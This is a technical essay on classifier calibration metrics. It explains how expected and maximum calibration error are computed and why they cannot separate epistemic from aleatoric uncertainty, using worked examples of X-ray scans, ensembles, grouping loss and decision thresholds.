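# Why expected and maximum calibration error miss epistemic uncertainty and robustness to input noise

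## Confidence, calibration and how the two errors are computed

Expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE) measure how closely a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of moles into benign and malignant, and most modern classifiers also give a probability with the class. A doctor may use the probability of malignancy to decide what to do, sending a patient home at 2% and ordering a biopsy at 20%. If one in ten of the patients marked 2% has a malignant mole, their risk is five times higher than the doctor was told, even if the classifier is good at picking the likelier class. ECE averages such mismatches, and MCE is the largest of them.

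Expected and maximum calibration error take little compute and need only one label per test input, which largely explains their popularity. But they don't show whether a middling probability reflects ignorance or a truly random outcome, or whether the probabilities remain reliable when the inputs are noisy, and users often want to know both. These omissions follow from how the two errors are computed.

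### From raw scores to confidence

A neural network that chooses among K classes ends in K raw scores, or logits, one for each class. These can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*, here 0.67.

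Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that 0.67 corresponds to a frequency. The three numbers are positive and sum to one, but whether two thirds of such predictions are right is an empirical matter. Calibration is the requirement that they should be. In the formulation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

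$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. This condition applies to groups of predictions. Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single prediction is either right or wrong, so a probability of 0.7 for a class must miss the label by 0.3 or 0.7.

Calibration is also a different property from accuracy, and in some ways a weak one. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the base rate. If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to have it. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann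 and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that a classifier is calibrated if it groups inputs by the value of any function of the input and reports the true class frequencies within each group. A typical problem therefore has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, ranging from useless to ideal.

### The reliability diagram and the two formulas

Evaluators cannot check the calibration condition directly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. Instead, they usually group similar values by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins, typically of equal width, and placing each prediction in the bin that contains its confidence. For each bin $B_m$, they then compute acc($B_m$), the share of its predictions that are correct, and conf($B_m$), the mean confidence of those predictions.

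A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint, because the predictions may cluster towards one end of the bin. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few inputs. Guo and colleagues therefore print a histogram of confidences alongside it.

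ECE and MCE are two ways of boiling the diagram down to a number. With n predictions in all,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions, while MCE takes the largest gap regardless of how many predictions lie behind it. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at just three levels of confidence, each in a bin of its own:

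| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07, and the largest gap gives an MCE of 0.25. The classifier is overconfident at every level, so ECE here equals the difference between the mean confidence of 0.83 and the overall accuracy of 0.76. The ten least confident predictions contribute as much to ECE as the fifty most confident ones. Those ten alone determine MCE, which makes it fragile. If one more of them had been right, MCE would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.15, but ECE only from 0.07 to 0.06.

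Both formulas depend on the bins, and the bins are a convenience of measurement, not a property of the classifier. Behind ECE stands a quantity without any bins, the *true calibration error*:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,\bigl|P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}) - \text{confidence}\bigr|\,\bigr]$$

The expectation runs over all the inputs the classifier might meet, not just those in the test set. The counterpart for MCE is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level. Guo and colleagues write the expectation as an integral over the distribution of confidences, which ECE approximates with a sum of one term per bin. For the approximation to become exact, the bins must shrink while the number of predictions in each grows. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) also assumes that accuracy is a Lipschitz continuous function of the predicted probability, which rules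 out sudden jumps between neighbouring values. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that the binned estimate on a real test set can be higher or lower than the true error.

Papers differ in what they call ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses the term for the population quantity and calls the estimate "Binning ECE", whereas *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) reserves ECE for the binned estimate. The second convention seems preferable because results tables nearly always report the binned estimate.

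### Calibration of what?

So far calibration has concerned only the predicted class, but there are stronger requirements when there are three or more classes. *Class-wise* calibration applies the condition to the probability of each class separately. For example, among all inputs to which the model gives a 10% probability of "pedestrian", 10% should contain a pedestrian, whether or not "pedestrian" was the predicted class. Calibration of the *whole probability vector* is stricter still. Among all inputs that receive the vector (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the three classes must occur with those frequencies.

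Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how much these conditions can differ. Their hypothetical classifier produces six vectors equally often, each a different ordering of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. When it gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and when it gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0.0, 0.7, 0.3). The probability of 0.1 for class 1 is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second, but correct on average. All the other errors cancel in the same way, so the classifier passes the top-class and class-wise tests even though each of its six vectors misstates the frequencies of at least two of the three classes.

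How the remaining probability is split among the other classes matters for some decisions. A driving system that is 90% sure the road is empty should probably behave differently if the other 10% is assigned to a person rather than an animal. The confidence is 0.9 in both cases, so ECE in its usual form does not distinguish them.

Calibration error computed only on the top class can still hide large errors, because it pools predictions of different classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example with two equally common types of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for the first type and disease 2 for the second, always with confidence 0.6. It is right about 20% of the first type and all of the second. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so the top-class calibration error is zero. But each patient knows which disease the model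 predicted, and given that prediction, the confidence of 0.6 is off by 0.4.

A milder version occurs in practice. Gupta and Ramdas examined a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the network's average accuracy almost matched its average confidence of 0.545. But within that bin, its predictions of one class were right about 20% of the time, and its predictions of another about 90%. Across four network designs, computing the error separately for each predicted class often gave two to three times the usual ECE.

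The weaker measure, which checks only the top class, prevails partly because stronger ones need more data. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, report a class-wise ECE next to the ordinary one, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines a class-wise MCE as the largest gap in any bin of any class. Both need enough predictions to fill the bins of every class. Measuring calibration for the whole probability vector requires bins for every combination of probabilities. Most of these bins stay empty, and Gupta and Ramdas consider the task infeasible with as few as four or five classes. In most papers, therefore, unqualified "ECE" refers to the top class.

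### Where the measures came from

The study of calibration has roots in weather forecasting and is much older than machine learning, but ECE and MCE are fairly recent. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced them in *Binary Classifier Calibration* to evaluate histogram binning, which corrects a classifier's scores by replacing each one with the share of positive cases in its bin. They proved that after this correction both errors shrink towards zero as the data grow, provided the number of bins does not grow too quickly. Later papers usually credit the measures to their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which repeats the definitions.

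These original definitions differ from current practice. They apply to a two-class classifier, sort its predictions into ten bins, and compare the mean probability of the *positive* class with the share of positive cases in each bin. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019), the definition did not specify how to draw the bins or how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues settled both points by using bins of equal width and the probability of the predicted class.

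The change in definition can alter the ECE even with two classes. Suppose a model gives half its inputs a positive-class probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and that 30% of the first half and 90% of the second are positive. The ECE is 0.1 under the original definition. Under the newer one, every prediction has confidence 0.8, because a positive-class probability of 0.2 is a prediction of "negative" with confidence 0.8. The accuracies of the two halves are 70% and 90%, which average to 80%, so the ECE is zero.

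A finding about neural networks made the measures famous. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ResNet had a much lower error rate, 27.8% against 44.9%, but its ECE was higher, 16.5% against 4.9%. They suggest a plausible explanation but say they have not proved causation. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence, and this higher confidence is not warranted on new inputs.

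Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides all the raw scores by one constant T before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy do not change. The chosen T is the value that minimises the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class) on held-out data. This single constant lowered the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and its MCE from 35.5% to 4.7%.

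The two errors do not always improve together. For a network that graded the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, temperature scaling cut ECE from 6.7% to 2.6% while MCE rose from 27.9% to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues remark that MCE appears very sensitive to the choice of bins and is poorly suited to small test sets, so the rise probably does not mean much.

Not every large network is badly calibrated. Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues, who found that a network's structure affects calibration more than its size does, and that some recent designs are among the best calibrated.

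### Current use

Lane counts 82 calibration metrics and estimates that about ten new ones have appeared every year since 2017. Xie, Tang and colleagues still use ECE as a main measure in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), for both image networks and fine-tuned language models of the Llama and Qwen families. With ordinary training, their ResNet-50 reaches 94.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.4% on CIFAR-10, and 76.8% accuracy and an ECE of 9.2% on CIFAR-100. They also found that ECE reaches its minimum early in training and then rises while accuracy barely improves, much the same pattern Guo and colleagues described nine years earlier.

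The standard way to compute ECE has hardly changed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) includes code for an ECE function that sorts predictions by their highest softmax probability into 15 bins of equal width. MCE appears less often, usually with ECE. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) defines both for a model that sorts galaxies by shape, and *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* computes both for tissue images, using 15 bins that each hold the same number of images. Some guidance now lists alternatives next to the original ECE. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for models that interpret optical pulse measurements, includes a version that replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

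### The vocabulary of uncertainty

Log loss belongs to a family of measures called *proper scoring rules*, whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Another member is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

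$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term (p − q)² vanishes only when p = q, and the other term does not depend on the forecast. Unlike ECE, such a score penalises the uninformative classifier that always reports the base rate. Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.5. A model that gives everyone 0.3 has a calibration error of zero, but its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than that of a model that reports the two risks correctly. However, the score also reflects qualities other than calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that a calibrated model can score badly, and that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently.

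A *corrupted input* is one that noise, blur, weather or a similar disturbance has altered without changing the task, such as a photograph of a dog taken in fog. ImageNet-C is a widely used collection of such images, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports calibration on both it and clean photographs. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on clean images is not guaranteed to calibrate the model on foggy ones.

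Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even when the true label probabilities for an input are known. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict how it will land. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about what those probabilities are. Someone handed a bent coin may also give heads a probability of 0.5, but only because they don't know how the bend affects it. A few hundred tosses would give them a better estimate, just as more data or a better model can reduce a classifier's epistemic uncertainty.

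One probability per class cannot express this distinction. A *second-order predictor* instead gives a distribution over probabilities, and there are several ways to build one. An *ensemble* consists of several separately trained models, and the user compares their predictions for the same input. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights rather than fixed values, and each draw from that distribution yields a prediction. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. *Monte Carlo dropout* also does this at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times, which approximates a Bayesian neural network with less computation.

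In each case the variance of the resulting probabilities for one input, their *spread*, serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Three ensemble members that give a class probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.7 and a spread of about 0.007, while three that all give 0.7 have the same mean and zero spread. Evaluators normally average the members' probabilities before computing ECE, so both ensembles enter the calculation as 0.7. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, consider it clear from the formulas alone that ECE and similar conventional measures cannot quantify this variability.

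## Why a calibration error cannot tell ignorance from chance

ECE and MCE miss the spread of an ensemble, and even when a model gives a single probability per input, they cannot show where its uncertainty comes from. A model may give 50% because the outcome is as random as a coin toss, or because it cannot distinguish two very different kinds of input. ECE and MCE are the same in both cases, however large the test set.

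The argument has three premises:

1. ECE and MCE depend only on the joint distribution of stated confidence and correctness.
2. With one label per input, that distribution reveals only the average true probability within a level set, meaning all the inputs to which the model gives the same output.
3. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how the true probabilities vary around that average, or how far a second-order predictor's probabilities spread. Both can change while the average stays fixed.

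If the premises are true, epistemic uncertainty can go from nothing to its maximum without moving either error.

### What single labels reveal

An evaluator computes ECE and MCE from two numbers per prediction, the model's confidence and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong, without using the inputs or the model's other outputs. Two models, or two populations of patients, that yield the same mix of these pairs therefore have the same ECE and MCE, whatever else differs between them.

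Now take a yes-or-no problem. Let S be the probability the model states for an input, Q the true probability that its label is 1, and Y the label itself. (With more classes, S is the confidence and Y is 1 when the predicted class is correct.) As the number of labelled inputs in a level set grows, the share of 1s among them approaches

$$C = P(Y=1 \mid S) = \mathbb{E}[Q \mid S]$$

which is the average true probability in the level set. A label can only be 0 or 1, so the share of 1s is all there is to learn from a pile of single labels with the same S. A million more labels would pin down C more precisely, but they would say nothing about how Q varies from input to input.

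That variation is what separates ignorance from chance. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, write the uncertainty in a level set as a sum, using the law of total variance:

$$\underbrace{C(1-C)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q) \mid S]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(Q \mid S)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The average C determines the total uncertainty, but not how much of it is epistemic and how much is due to chance. When C is 0.5, the epistemic part can be anything from 0 to 0.25. When C is 0.9, it can be anything from 0 to 0.09, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. It is 0 if every input has a 90% chance of being positive, and 0.09 if nine in ten inputs are certain positives and the rest are certain negatives. A confident model can therefore be perfectly calibrated in both cases.

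Uncertainty can also be partly epistemic and partly aleatoric. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a calibrated predictor that gives heads 50% because it cannot distinguish coins with opposite biases. If half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20%, the epistemic part of the variance is 0.09 and the aleatoric part is 0.16. For fair coins, they are 0 and 0.25.

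The argument also applies to MCE, which reports the worst bin instead of averaging over bins, because the gap in each bin is already a difference between two averages. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, some of whom are certain to have it while the others have a risk of only 20%. If the two subgroups are equally large, the average risk is 60% and the gap is zero, yet the stated risk is wrong by 40 percentage points for every patient. Narrower bins would not help, because MCE takes its maximum over levels of confidence, not over patients, and all these patients received the same number.

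Gharoun and colleagues raise a related problem with high-confidence bins, where wrong predictions can have the same confidence as right ones and are hidden by the average. But if 95 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.95 are right, the five errors are exactly what calibration requires, and they may be chance errors that no model could have avoided. They count against the model only if a better model could have anticipated them, and the bin doesn't show whether one could.

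ECE and MCE measure one kind of ignorance, the gap between S and C. For example, if a model gives a probability of 50% to inputs of which 70% are positive, its probabilities are wrong, and more data could correct them. ECE and MCE do not measure the variation of Q around C.

### Two piles of X-rays

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each of 1,000 scans, and one doctor labels each scan.

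In one scenario, every scan is ambiguous, and doctors would split evenly over each of them. In the other, half the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell which are which. Either way, the evaluator ends up with 1,000 different scans, each marked 50%, and about 500 labels of "cast". (At exactly 50% the choice of predicted class is arbitrary, but whichever class the evaluator counts as the prediction, it is right about half the time.)

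| | All scans ambiguous | Even mix of clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of "cast" | 0.5 for every scan | 1 for half, 0 for half |
| Average true probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between stated and average probability | 0 | 0 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.25 |

A hospital would want to treat the two groups of scans differently. More training data will not improve the predictions for the ambiguous scans, and a second doctor is as likely to contradict the first as to agree. A better model or any competent doctor could classify the clear scans correctly. Two independent labels per scan would distinguish the groups, since doctors would disagree only about the ambiguous scans. Researchers have built measures of epistemic uncertainty on that idea.

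The example assumes, as Ahdritz and colleagues state, that nothing available to the predictor separates the clear positives from the clear negatives. If an evaluator finds a feature of the scans that does, such as the hospital they came from, the evaluator can split the pile by that feature and compare the share of casts in each part. Single labels can therefore sometimes reveal ignorance when an evaluator combines them with the inputs, but ECE and MCE still miss it because they ignore the scans.

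Drawing on earlier work by Barber, Johnson and colleagues note that with one label per input, it is in general impossible to tell how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without making assumptions about the true ones. If an evaluator finds no feature of the scans that predicts their labels, the scans may be ambiguous, or the evaluator may have missed such a feature.

### Two ensembles with the same average

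A second-order predictor reports its own epistemic uncertainty, but ECE and MCE do not measure that uncertainty when they are computed from the average prediction. Suppose two ensembles have two members each. In the first, both members give every scan in the pile a probability of 0.5. In the second, one member gives every scan 0 and the other gives every scan 1. The variance between members is zero in the first ensemble and 0.25, the largest possible value, in the second. Both ensembles average to 0.5 on every scan, so they have the same ECE and MCE.

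Either ensemble could face either pile, which makes four combinations:

| | All scans ambiguous (epistemic part 0) | Even mix of clear cases (epistemic part 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Members at 0.5 and 0.5 (spread 0) | Spread is right | Spread is far too low |
| Members at 0 and 1 (spread 0.25) | Spread is far too high | Spread is right |

The averaged prediction has zero calibration error in all four cases. An evaluator who relied on this measure would give a perfect score even when an ensemble's uncertainty is attributed entirely to chance but comes entirely from ignorance, or the reverse.

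Computing ECE separately for each member would distinguish the two ensembles. A member that gives every scan a probability of 0 or 1 is always certain but right only half the time, so its gap is 0.5. However, the gap is 0.5 for both piles. It shows that each member is overconfident, but not whether the members' disagreement is a good estimate of anything.

The mismatches also occur without extreme numbers. Johnson and colleagues trained several kinds of second-order predictor on a yes-or-no problem in which the true probability varied slowly in some regions and rapidly in others. Even with a large training set, the members of an ensemble agreed closely in the region they could not fit, because they all had the same limitation. This corresponds to the top right cell of the table. By contrast, evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output a distribution over probabilities, reported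 high uncertainty in a region where it fitted well.

### Why a proper scoring rule does not separate them

The Brier score penalises a model for ignoring useful information, as ECE does not, so it is natural to ask whether it can distinguish the two piles. The way to find out is to split its expected value into parts. Start from the identity

$$S - Y = (S - C) + (C - Q) + (Q - Y)$$

and square both sides. This gives three squared terms and three cross terms, and every cross term averages to zero. Two of them contain (Q − Y). For a given input, S, C and Q are fixed numbers and the average of Y is Q, so these terms cancel out. The remaining one is the product of (S − C) and (C − Q). Within a level set S and C are constant and the average of Q is C, so it cancels as well. What remains is

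$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Calibration loss is similar to ECE but squares the calibration errors. *Grouping loss* is the loss from giving one probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ, and it equals the epistemic part of the earlier formula, averaged over level sets. Irreducible loss is the aleatoric part. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the sum of calibration loss and grouping loss the epistemic loss, since a better model could remove both.

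Calibration loss is 0 for both piles. The ambiguous scans have a grouping loss of 0 and an irreducible loss of 0.25, while the mix of clear cases has a grouping loss of 0.25 and an irreducible loss of 0. The Brier score is 0.25 for both piles. Log loss is also the same for both, about 0.69, as is any other score that uses only the stated probability and a single label. Grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to the average of C(1 − C), so one can rise and the other fall by the same amount without changing the total.

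Unlike a calibration error, a proper scoring rule can compare the epistemic loss of two models. Two models tested on the same inputs have the same irreducible loss, so any difference in their expected Brier scores is a difference in epistemic loss. If a new model learns to read the clear cases, its score on them falls from 0.25 to 0, while its ECE stays at zero. No model can improve on 0.25 for the ambiguous scans. But a single score doesn't show how much the model could still improve. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have the best possible probabilities or poor ones.

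Calibration loss and grouping loss can also move in opposite directions. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains how this happens in a decision tree, which sorts inputs into leaves and estimates one probability per leaf. A tree with many small leaves can separate inputs that differ, which tends to lower grouping loss. But each leaf then contains fewer training examples, so its estimate is noisier and calibration loss tends to rise. Someone who chose between trees by ECE alone could therefore pick the less informative one.

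Averaging the members' Brier scores takes the whole second-order distribution into account, not just its mean, but it penalizes any spread because the average always equals the Brier score of the mean prediction plus the spread. On both piles, the ensemble with both members at 0.5 therefore scores 0.25, and the one with members at 0 and 1 scores 0.5. The ensemble without spread gets the better score even on the clear cases, where a spread of 0.25 is right.

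More elaborate losses do not seem to fix this. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses researchers had proposed for training second-order predictors give them no incentive to report epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) generalised the result, finding that no loss function seems to reward faithful reports from second-order predictors as proper scoring rules do for ordinary ones.

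The right spread has no settled definition. The tables above use the variance of the true probabilities in the level set. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) instead compares second-order predictors with a reference distribution derived from ordinary training. That reference depends on the class of models, the loss and the optimisation algorithm, and the paper warns against treating it as the ground truth.

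### How much grouping loss real networks have

This would matter little if inputs with the same confidence usually had similar true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on ordinary test sets with one label per image, estimating a lower bound on the grouping loss because the true probabilities are unknown.

Their method searches a level set for regions where the network is right more or less often than average. Suppose a network is right 70% of the time on inputs where its confidence is 0.7, but 60% of the time on one half of those inputs and 80% on the other. The variance between the halves is 0.01, so the grouping loss at that confidence level is at least 0.01. It may be larger, because true probabilities can also vary within each half.

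For image networks, the procedure was as follows:

1. Divide the test images into two halves with the same distribution of confidence, and sort the predictions in each half into 15 bins of equal width.
2. In each bin, use one half of the images to train a decision tree that looks for regions with different accuracy. The tree works on the output of the network's penultimate layer, not on the pixels.
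3. Measure the accuracy of each region on the other half, so that the tree gets no credit for patterns that arose by luck.
4. Compute the variance between the regions and subtract two corrections. One removes the variance that small regions show by chance. The other removes the variance that comes from putting slightly different confidences in one bin.

In simulations with a known grouping loss, the method gave a tight lower bound on that loss when it used the corrections and enough regions. Without the corrections, it substantially overestimated the loss.

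They applied it to 15 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, and to larger versions of several of them. One test set was ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 of those classes. They measured each network before and after *isotonic regression*, a recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve from stated to corrected confidence. They fitted the curve on half of the test images, so the recalibration was matched to the unusual data. These are some of the results, with both losses on the scale of the Brier score:

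| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Calibration loss, before → after | Grouping loss (lower bound), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| ViT B-16 | ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 → 0.000 | 0.019 → 0.021 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 → 0.000 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet-1K | 82.1% | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |

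After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny looks perfect by any measure based on calibration, but it has a grouping loss of 0.039. This loss is a variance, so the standard deviation is about 0.20, and the true chance of being right typically differs from the stated confidence by about 20 percentage points, possibly more. The network was strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another, and the two errors cancelled in every bin. Judging by the images, the regions differed in how realistic the pictures were and what kind of rendition they showed.

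Recalibration left the grouping loss in place because isotonic regression takes the model's confidence as its only input. Two images with the same confidence before the correction therefore have the same confidence after it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a perfect or reversible correction of this kind leaves grouping loss unchanged, and that a correction which merges different confidences can increase it but never reduce it.

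On ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs they found little or no grouping loss. They found the same pattern in a language model, a version of BART fine-tuned to recognise five of the ten topics in a set of Yahoo Answers questions. The bound on grouping loss was 0.000 on the five familiar topics and 0.015 on the five new ones, both before and after recalibration. Grouping loss therefore seems to be mainly a problem for inputs unlike the training data, though those are also the inputs on which users have most reason to ask whether a model is reliable.

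Low estimates of the grouping loss deserve less weight than high ones, because the estimate is a lower bound, and a bound near zero is compatible with a large loss. The tree uses the network's penultimate layer, so it can't separate the clear positives from the clear negatives if the network has discarded the information that distinguishes them before that layer. The estimate for the mixed pile of X-rays would then be near zero, although the true grouping loss is 0.25. The method is therefore better at detecting that a network has failed to use information it represents than that the information is missing from its representation.

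### Does the difference matter for a single decision?

One could accept this and still argue that a doctor needs only the total uncertainty, because if half of the patients with a given score need a cast, the sensible decision is the same whether the 50% comes from chance or ignorance.

A doctor who must act at once, with no other information, gains nothing from knowing the source of the uncertainty. Suppose an unnecessary cast counts as a loss of 1, failing to put a cast on a bone that needs one counts as a loss of 4, and correct decisions count as 0. The expected loss is lowest if the doctor applies a cast whenever the probability that the bone needs one is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. At 50%, every patient in both piles gets a cast, and the average loss in each pile is 0.5. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that, for yes-or-no decisions,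 no rule based on the model's output alone does better than comparing the calibrated probability with the threshold that the losses imply.

But doctors can usually find out more before they act. Suppose a second opinion adds a loss of 0.1 and always settles a clear case. It lowers the average loss from 0.5 to 0.1 for the mixed pile, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 for the ambiguous pile, where no opinion changes the odds. Whether to ask therefore depends on the split between ignorance and chance, which the calibrated 50% does not show. The same goes for a hospital deciding whether to pay for a better model.

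Perez-Lebel and colleagues also work out how much grouping loss can cost. Let R be the regret, meaning the average extra cost of deciding by the calibrated probability C when one could have used the true probabilities. Let t be the threshold, K the sum of the costs of the two kinds of error, and G the grouping loss in the level set. Then

$$K \max(0,\, G - V) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{K}{2}\left(\sqrt{G + (C-t)^2} - |C-t|\right)$$

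where V is (1 − C)(C − t) if C is at or above the threshold and C(t − C) if it is below. V is the largest variance that the true probabilities can have without any of them calling for a different decision. For the mixed X-rays, K is 5, G is 0.25 and V is 0.15, so the regret lies between 0.5 and about 0.71. The actual regret is 0.5, since half the patients get a cast they don't need. For the ambiguous X-rays G is zero, and so is the regret.

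The formula shows that the objection nearly holds when C is far from the threshold, even if more information is available. V is then large, and a moderate grouping loss may not change any decisions. As C approaches the threshold, V shrinks to zero, and at the threshold any grouping loss makes some decisions suboptimal. The source of a model's uncertainty therefore matters most when C is near the threshold.

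Experiments on hate-speech detection suggest that ECE predicts these losses poorly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained language models on 14 datasets, at 11 decision thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They examined which measures predict how much more a model gains from further training, such as fine-tuning its last layer, than from simple recalibration. An estimate based on the bounds above explained about half of the variation in this extra gain (r² of about 0.5). ECE, MCE, the Brier score and a standard measure of ranking quality each explained a tenth or less. The unexplained half is partly due to the method, because the estimate is only the midpoint between two bounds.

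### Do ensembles make ECE an indirect measure?

Another, more empirical defence of ECE is that a low value may be indirect evidence that a model accounts for epistemic uncertainty well. Practitioners often use ensembles because averaging the members' predictions can lower ECE, and it does so through disagreement between the members, which is supposed to reflect epistemic uncertainty.

If three overconfident networks assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 to a class, their average is 0.70. When the networks disagree mainly on inputs they tend to get wrong, averaging lowers confidence where it was too high, and expected calibration error (ECE) falls. An evaluator who compares an ensemble with its overconfident members, without recalibrating either, can reasonably take the lower ECE as a sign that the disagreement is informative. Comparisons on corrupted inputs are often made this way.

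The inference does not hold outside those conditions. Good epistemic estimates sometimes produce a low ECE, but temperature scaling can also lower ECE sharply without helping a network separate ignorance from chance, so a low ECE doesn't imply that the epistemic estimates are good.

Averaging models' predictions can also raise ECE while making the predictions better. Suppose positive and negative cases are equally common, and two models each give a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. They agree on 68% of inputs, where they are right 94% of the time but their average confidence is still only 0.8. On the other inputs the average is 0.5, which matches the frequency of positive cases. The ensemble's Brier score improves to 0.13, but its ECE rises from zero to about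 0.10 (0.68 × 0.14), so it scores worse on ECE than either model alone.

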